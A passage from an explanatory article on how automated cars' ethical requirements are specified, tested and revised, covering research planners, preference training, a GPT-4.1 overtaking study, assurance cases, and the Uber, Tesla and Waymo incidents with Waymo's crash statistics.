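| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | The car is within 8 metres, with a further reduction after 5 seconds |
| Driver | Getting there quickly | The car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |

Past each limit, the score falls as

$$R=e^{-0.2x}$$

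where $x$ is the number of metres or seconds beyond it. For the cyclist, the framework multiplies a score for distance by a score for time. The formula gives 0.82 for 1 unit beyond the limit and 0.67 for 2, so it drops below 0.7 at about 1.8. The car can therefore be 1.8 metres over a line that it must not cross before the policymaker's score triggers a new plan.

In the simulation, the car approaches a slow cyclist on a narrow road where overtaking requires entering the opposite lane. Without the check, the car follows the cyclist in stop-and-go traffic and reaches its destination after 35 seconds. With the check, the driver's score falls below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds, and the planner can then temporarily lower the penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit. The car breaks the rule to overtake the cyclist and reaches its destination after 18 seconds.

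An engineer can see from the scores that the driver's impatience triggered the new plan, but not why overtaking was the right response. The framework does not choose between alternatives, and overtaking is possible here because the planner lowered the penalty for breaking the lane rule. If the planner had instead raised the penalty for driving close to the cyclist, the car might have dropped back.

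Dropping back also shows that the driver's score is a poor measure of delay, because it tracks time spent close to the cyclist. The score stays at 1 as long as the car is more than 12 metres from the cyclist, so a car could follow 13 metres behind all the way to its destination and get full marks from all three people, even though the driver would arrive just as late.

The framework's formal description requires every score to meet a threshold of 0.7. But to keep the cyclist's score above 0.7, the car must stay more than 6 metres away, which is impossible when overtaking on a narrow two-lane road. In practice, the threshold serves as a warning, and the planner may still choose a path that violates it.

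Suryana and colleagues therefore extended the method to compare paths. They scored each path $T$ as

$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_i w_iF_i(T)$$

where $F_i(T)$ is person $i$'s average score over the whole path and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The balance function $B(w)$ is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero. They compared three ways of overtaking, with a small, medium or large gap, against staying behind. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

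Few cyclists would accept that as a fair balance. Averaging the score over the path probably contributes to this result. If the cyclist's score is 0.2 for one second of a 20-second path and 1 for the rest, the average is still 0.96, even though that second may be the only dangerous one. Requiring a minimum gap would prevent this.

The balance function doesn't help the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number and can't change their order. Suryana and colleagues found that small changes in the weights could change which path won, and they left how to choose the weights to future research. They also acknowledge that a police officer might see crossing the line as simply illegal, rather than as a matter of degree.

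### Training on human preferences

A reviewer can find the relevant numbers in all of these planners, but not in a learned planner, where no number corresponds to a particular rule.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a component trained to take over when braking can't prevent a collision. It chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. They described each scenario with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction.

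Two people with no formal training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethical one. A reward model learned to predict their choices using the formula

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

where $R$ is the score that the model gives an outcome and $P(A\succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$. If $A$ scores 1 point more than $B$, the probability is 73%. The component then learned by trial and error to get high rewards, with a weight of 70% on the raters' preferences and 30% on fixed safety rules.

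In the researchers' tests, the driving software chose the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians only 42.5% of the time. When they trained it directly on a programmed reward instead of human preferences, that rose to 90.3%. They also trained a version on what they called a Kantian rule, which was to always stay on course. It learned the rule reliably, but this shows only that the training software worked, since the correct action was always the same.

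Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties, and that the component learned this preference from them. The evidence for this is weak. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, but after training on human preferences the component never swerved left. Always swerving left would have been correct more often than the component was. The researchers' analysis also suggests that the reward model fitted noise in the preferences. With only two raters, they can't separate a common moral view from one person's habits or a training failure.

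The study shows that asking people which outcome they prefer is a different task from teaching a car to follow a stated principle. A company that trained a car on preferences could produce behaviour that matches neither its written requirements nor the wider public's views.

### Testing whether a model responds to reasons

A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, so engineers can give it reasons in words. It can recommend a manoeuvre and explain why, but the explanation may not be what led to the recommendation. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating human reasons in a model's instructions changed its decisions.

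They used a version of the double-yellow-line scene from the Delft expert interviews, in which the car had been following the cyclist for 24 seconds. Some instructions only told the model that it was making decisions for an automated car. Others added the experts' 13 categories of reasons, told it to put avoiding physical harm first, and explained how to weigh the rest. The researchers also tried asking the model to reason step by step or to compare the two options in separate branches. They ran each version 30 times on three models from OpenAI:

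| Instructions | Overtakes, GPT-4.1 | Overtakes, GPT-4.1 mini | Overtakes, GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role and reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role and reasons, separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, the models never overtook, even when they had to reason step by step or compare branches. The added text clearly changed the two larger models' decisions, not just their explanations. But the researchers always included all 13 categories, so the results don't show which reasons mattered. The models may also have been following the instructions for weighing reasons against the law, without responding to the reasons themselves.

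The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 variations of the situation in which a vehicle was coming the other way. Using a statistical model of the results, they estimated a 12% chance of overtaking when the oncoming vehicle was 1.7 seconds from a collision, and 74% at 8.5 seconds. In the 1.7-second case, adding a vehicle behind the car raised the chance to 35%, while saying that the passenger was in a hurry lowered it to 6%. The time spent following the cyclist made no detectable difference, although several experts had cited delay and the cyclist's discomfort as reasons to overtake.

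The length of the explanation had a larger effect than some of these reasons. In an earlier test with an oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 with separate branches overtook in 28 of 30 runs when its explanation had no length limit, and in none when the researchers asked for a few sentences. Whether the software meets a requirement for safe overtaking should not depend on how long its explanation is.

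Suryana and colleagues counted overtaking in this test as agreement with the experts, but the experts had been considering an empty lane. The model may therefore have made the better decision when it gave short explanations and did not overtake. With short explanations, it still overtook in 29 of 30 runs when the opposite lane was empty and nobody was behind.

The longer answers were also too slow for driving. They took almost 20 seconds on average in the oncoming-vehicle test, more than twice the 8.5 seconds before a possible collision. The shorter answers took 5 to 6 seconds, but a car approaching the pedestrian crossing at 25 mph has less than 3. Because of cost and limited access, the researchers didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.2, which might be faster or respond differently. Until a model can answer in time, engineers could use it to look for problems in a planned policy before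 the car is on the road, and leave decisions at the crossing to faster software with a fixed limit on speed.

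## Showing that the requirements are met and revising them after failures

People outside the company need evidence to know that a car never exceeds 11 mph past a hidden kerb, and they may also doubt that 11 mph was the right limit. Safety engineers in fields such as aviation and defence answer similar doubts with an assurance case. The safety case that the new UN rules require is one example. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted the method after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and some researchers now also want to use it for ethics.

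### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A company might claim that its car can stop for anyone who steps out from behind a parked van, and offer the records of 500 track tests as evidence. It would then argue that those tests support the claim, for instance because they covered every road surface in the operational design domain. Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. A critic can then point to the exact step that fails, for instance because the tests were done only on dry roads.

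Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, extend the method to ethics. British law requires a system's overall risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet that standard while putting the risk on different people. Engineers have had no established place to record why they preferred one of them. An ethics assurance case provides one, in five steps:

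1. Show that the developers followed a professional code of conduct.
2. State the ethics that the car's behaviour should reflect, and justify them against local law and social norms.
3. Choose a "risk profile", which is a written priority about which risks to reduce first, and derive design requirements from it.
4. Show that the car meets those requirements.
5. Look for behaviour that conflicts with the stated ethics after launch, and correct it.

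Menon and Alexander describe ten risk profiles. For example, "exposure" prioritizes a chosen group, such as children, and "fairness in outcome" reduces the highest risks before any lower ones.

Here is how one branch of the case might look for the van that hides the kerb near the crossing:

| Claim | Content | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The ethics are clear | Protecting people who may step out matters more than a few seconds' delay | Consultation records and written reasons |
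| They suit the place | Local law and road users support slowing here | Legal review and interviews |
| A risk profile reflects them | "Exposure", with pedestrians as the chosen group | Notes on the profiles the team rejected |
| The design reflects the profile | At most 11 mph where someone could appear 5 metres ahead | Braking calculations |
| The car complies | It keeps to the limit in tests and in service | Track tests and speed logs |
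| The company corrects later conflicts | Drivers behind may start overtaking the slowed car | Near-miss reports |

A reviewer could challenge the braking calculations because they ignore wet leaves. If leaves cut the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, as in the earlier example, a car doing 11 mph needs about 6.5 metres to stop. The company would have to lower the limit to about 9 mph on surfaces with wet leaves or withdraw the claim for those surfaces.

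Menon and Alexander don't say who should sign off the case, though they expect regulators to question it. They also accept that nobody can show that a car is "100% ethical", so they limit the main claim to what is reasonably practicable.

### A case for a whole robotaxi service

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, ask the broader question of whether a company should run the service at all. The main claim in their argument pattern is that using the system is ethically acceptable, meaning the people affected "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it. The argument rests on four principles (justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respecting human autonomy), supported by transparency.

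Their imagined example is a robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The team draws up three tables covering the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy for each group, including passengers, pedestrians, residents and human taxi drivers. An entry under autonomy might be that a woman travelling alone at night doesn't want the car to pick up a drunken stag party.

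The team then checks how these benefits and burdens are shared. No group may bear only risk, so taxi drivers who could lose their jobs need some benefit or compensation, such as retraining. The service also must not entrench inequalities, for example by being hard for disabled people to use. Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable if the team can't remove such problems. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. For example, they might agree to the service on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if air quality falls below an agreed level.

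Menon and Alexander's method is better for tracing a speed limit back to a value, but developers choose that value and may choose poorly. Porter and colleagues' method opens that choice to discussion but gives engineers little help with deriving the speed limit. A company could use the crossing branch as evidence about harm within the wider case, but someone would still have to decide which objections are reasonable. If a taxi driver rejects retraining as inadequate, the definition alone can't settle whether the company may go ahead.

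Neither publication includes a completed case for a real vehicle. Porter and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers haven't worked out how to measure several things in their tables, such as psychological harm.

### Justifying a decision already taken

A company will often write its case after it has built the car and wants to launch it. Suppose its planner passes the van at 17 mph. The company could choose "fairness in improvement", a profile that aims to reduce everyone's risk by a similar amount compared with human drivers, and present tests in which the car achieves this. Each step might be sound, but the company would have chosen the profile to fit the planner, and a reader might never learn that anyone had considered 11 mph.

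Menon and Alexander deliberately let developers enter selfish motives, such as avoiding bad publicity. Developers must still justify the resulting ethics against social norms, and Menon and Alexander expect the justification to be weak in such cases. This requirement helps only if companies are honest about their motives. An earlier version of the method, in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2017), also includes a gap analysis, in which developers list where the design departs from the stated ethics and justify each departure.

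Porter and colleagues warn against treating their template as a checklist. They want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented in the discussion, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep powerful participants from dominating it. The independent person is a weak safeguard if the company pays them and can ignore their advice. It would help more if the company had to state before testing which results would make it withdraw a claim, and if a critic's reply appeared alongside the finished case.

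### Testing whether a car is considerate

Menon and Alexander point out that risk profiles can't show whether a car drives considerately, because they cover only safety. To test this, engineers first need a measurable stand-in, such as the earlier requirement to begin braking 25 metres before a crossing where someone is waiting. If the car meets this requirement in 3,000 test approaches without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 approaches, provided the tests resemble real driving.

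They also need to test the stand-in. They could show early braking to 200 pedestrians and late braking to another 200, and ask each one whether the car is going to give way. If 170 people in the first group understand and only 120 in the second do, early braking is the better signal. But the experiment can't show whether leaving 30 people in 200 unsure is acceptable, or whether the car is considerate to the driver behind, who has to slow down every time someone stands near the kerb waiting for a bus.

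The results may also go out of date. Menon and Alexander argue that an automated car should behave as other drivers might plausibly expect an automated car to behave, which may differ from how a human would drive. As people get used to such cars, their expectations will change, and engineers will have to repeat the tests.

### Uber's missing requirement

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

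The software predicted movement partly by assigning objects typical goals, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It assigned no such goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could still predict that they would cross if it consistently classified them as pedestrians. It detected this woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

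The car was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. The software limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, but the car could still have stopped in about 42 metres. However, the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator who was supposed to supervise the car had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone had been streaming a television show.

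Uber therefore had no requirement to respond to people wherever they cross, and its emergency braking rule was bad. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. Uber also kept Volvo's system active and put a second operator in each car. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing on public roads to submit safety reports, and that NHTSA evaluate those reports.

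The woman was breaking Arizona law, but people often cross where the law doesn't allow it, so a requirement that protects only law-abiding pedestrians is not enough. Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times, so more driving might not have revealed the omission on its own.

### Tesla's rolling stops

A car can also do exactly what its engineers specified and still be at fault. In October 2020 Tesla released a "rolling stop" function for Full Self-Driving (Beta), software that a human driver has to supervise. The function let the car travel at up to 5.6 mph, without stopping, through a junction where every road has a stop sign.

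NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for Tesla's rolling-stop function to operate. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at below 5.6 mph. It also needed good visibility, speed limits of 30 mph or less on every road, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Engineers could have verified each condition and concluded that the function worked.

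However, most states require a full stop, according to The Drive. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then agreed to disable the function through a software update, in a recall covering 53,822 vehicles. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Tesla knew of no collisions and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues".

The absence of collisions doesn't justify the requirement. One condition for rolling through a stop sign was that the car had *detected* no pedestrians or cyclists, so if its cameras missed a cyclist, it could roll through just when a full stop would have given it more time to notice them. Many human drivers also roll through stop signs, and perhaps the law should allow this at empty junctions, but Tesla should have asked lawmakers for an exception before programming its cars to do it.

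### Waymo and school buses

Every US state requires vehicles to halt for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this rule in 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations that autumn. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a student was still in the road during one of them.

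Waymo updated its software by 17 November. By 1 December Austin had recorded a 20th violation, and Waymo issued a recall that month. The district had asked Waymo to stay away while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

An incident on 12 January 2026 shows why changing the driving software may not be enough. According to the NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The requirement therefore has to cover remote assistants too. For example, Waymo could forbid them to let a car proceed until the video clearly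 shows that the stop arm is folded.

In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

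### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, one of Waymo's engineering directors said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. So Waymo had foreseen both kinds of problem in general terms.

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. According to Waymo's recall report, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), the cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" or failing to recognise the zone. Better perception could fix the recognition failure, but to correct the priorities, the engineers would have to decide which hazards, if any, justify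 entering a closed lane where people may be working.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 cars in June and, after making changes, resumed the rides in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states.

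In most of the construction failures, the cars didn't meet a known requirement. The police incident is harder to classify from outside Waymo. A rule to pull over when a siren sounds wouldn't cover a traffic break, in which the police want drivers to slow down and stay behind them. The company may have had no suitable rule, or its car may have failed to recognise the situation.

In late 2025 a Waymo car drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles while officers had their guns drawn, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. Officials in San Francisco had complained that the cars repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Stillman that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive such cars away. A rule that makes the car stop whenever it is unsure is therefore not enough. The requirement also needs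 to cover how the car gets out of the way.

### An 82% reduction in injury crashes

Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Potter (2026) reports the 82% figure alongside the freeway ban in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

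Waymo counts crashes in which anyone was reported injured, whoever was at fault, and divides by the miles its cars drove without a human driver. It compares this rate with one for human drivers in the areas where it operates, based largely on police records. Because people don't report every crash to the police, Waymo raises the human rate. The size of this adjustment matters, but Waymo's rate would probably be lower even without it. If the police missed a third of human drivers' injury crashes, leaving out the adjustment would change an 82% reduction in injury crashes to 73%.

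Independent analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's earlier claim to be safer than human drivers, according to NPR. But the claim compares Waymo with ordinary drivers, an easier standard than the careful and competent driver in Britain's draft principles.

The school bus and construction failures don't affect the 82% reduction, because Waymo reported no injuries in those incidents. Even a serious crash would hardly change it. Suppose Waymo had 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000. If a robotaxi drove into a road crew and injured four people, the reduction would fall from 82% to 81.9%.

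Software errors can also repeat across a fleet, as they did when seven cars drove into a lane closure on the same day in May. The injury total can't show how likely the next such error is to kill someone.

When a fleet grows, residents can be right that accidents are increasing even as the company is right that its cars are improving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

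Waymo says that it is also safer than human drivers around school buses. That may be true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But it isn't a good reason to tolerate the violations, because Waymo can update its whole fleet or keep its cars away from the buses for an hour. Preventing injuries elsewhere doesn't make it acceptable to expose a child to a risk that the company could easily remove.

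The cars' good overall safety record is a reason to let them keep operating, and their specific failures are reasons to restrict where they do so. California did roughly this by banning them from freeways but not city streets. The ban may also cause harm, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. To find out whether it prevents more harm than it causes, the DMV would need crash rates for freeways alone and an estimate of the danger to road crews.

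### Updating requirements from the field

Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that most conventional processes assume engineers can write complete requirements before a system goes into operation. These incidents suggest that companies should plan to revise them. When something goes wrong, engineers first need to find out whether a requirement was missing, wrong or unmet, because fixing the software won't help if it was following a bad requirement.

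A collision in January 2026 shows how hard this can be. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out between cars in a queue. The child reported minor injuries. The car braked and may have met all its requirements. At that speed, the car in the parked-van example could stop for someone who appeared 10 metres ahead but not 5. Waymo should therefore ask both whether the software reacted quickly enough and whether 17 mph was too fast beside a queue of cars at a school.

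While engineers work on a repair, the company can narrow the operational design domain, but these temporary restrictions need testing too. According to NHTSA, after Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, before it had a permanent remedy. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

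The engineers should then rerun the old tests and check the revised rules for contradictions, which software can partly automate. They should also set a target failure rate for the new version in real traffic. If the old software failed at one school bus in 1,000, the new version would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show a tenfold improvement with 95% confidence. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it could collect that evidence within weeks or months of term time, but it would have to review every encounter rather than wait for citations.

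Someone outside the company should decide whether the evidence is sufficient. CBT News reports that Waymo's own safety board voted for the construction recall in June, a sign that its internal checks work to some extent. But the cars returned to freeways in July and entered another closure in November. In an assurance case, the May incidents should have invalidated the claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes, and a regulator could have refused to accept the claim again without new evidence. NHTSA's planned tests of driving skills might eventually provide some of that evidence.

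Companies also need to look for failures that nobody reports. Austin's school district documented what happened around its buses and wrote to Waymo, but a pedestrian who steps back from the kerb because a car came too fast will probably cross later without reporting it. Engineers would have to search the car's recordings for such moments and ask people at the crossing what happened.
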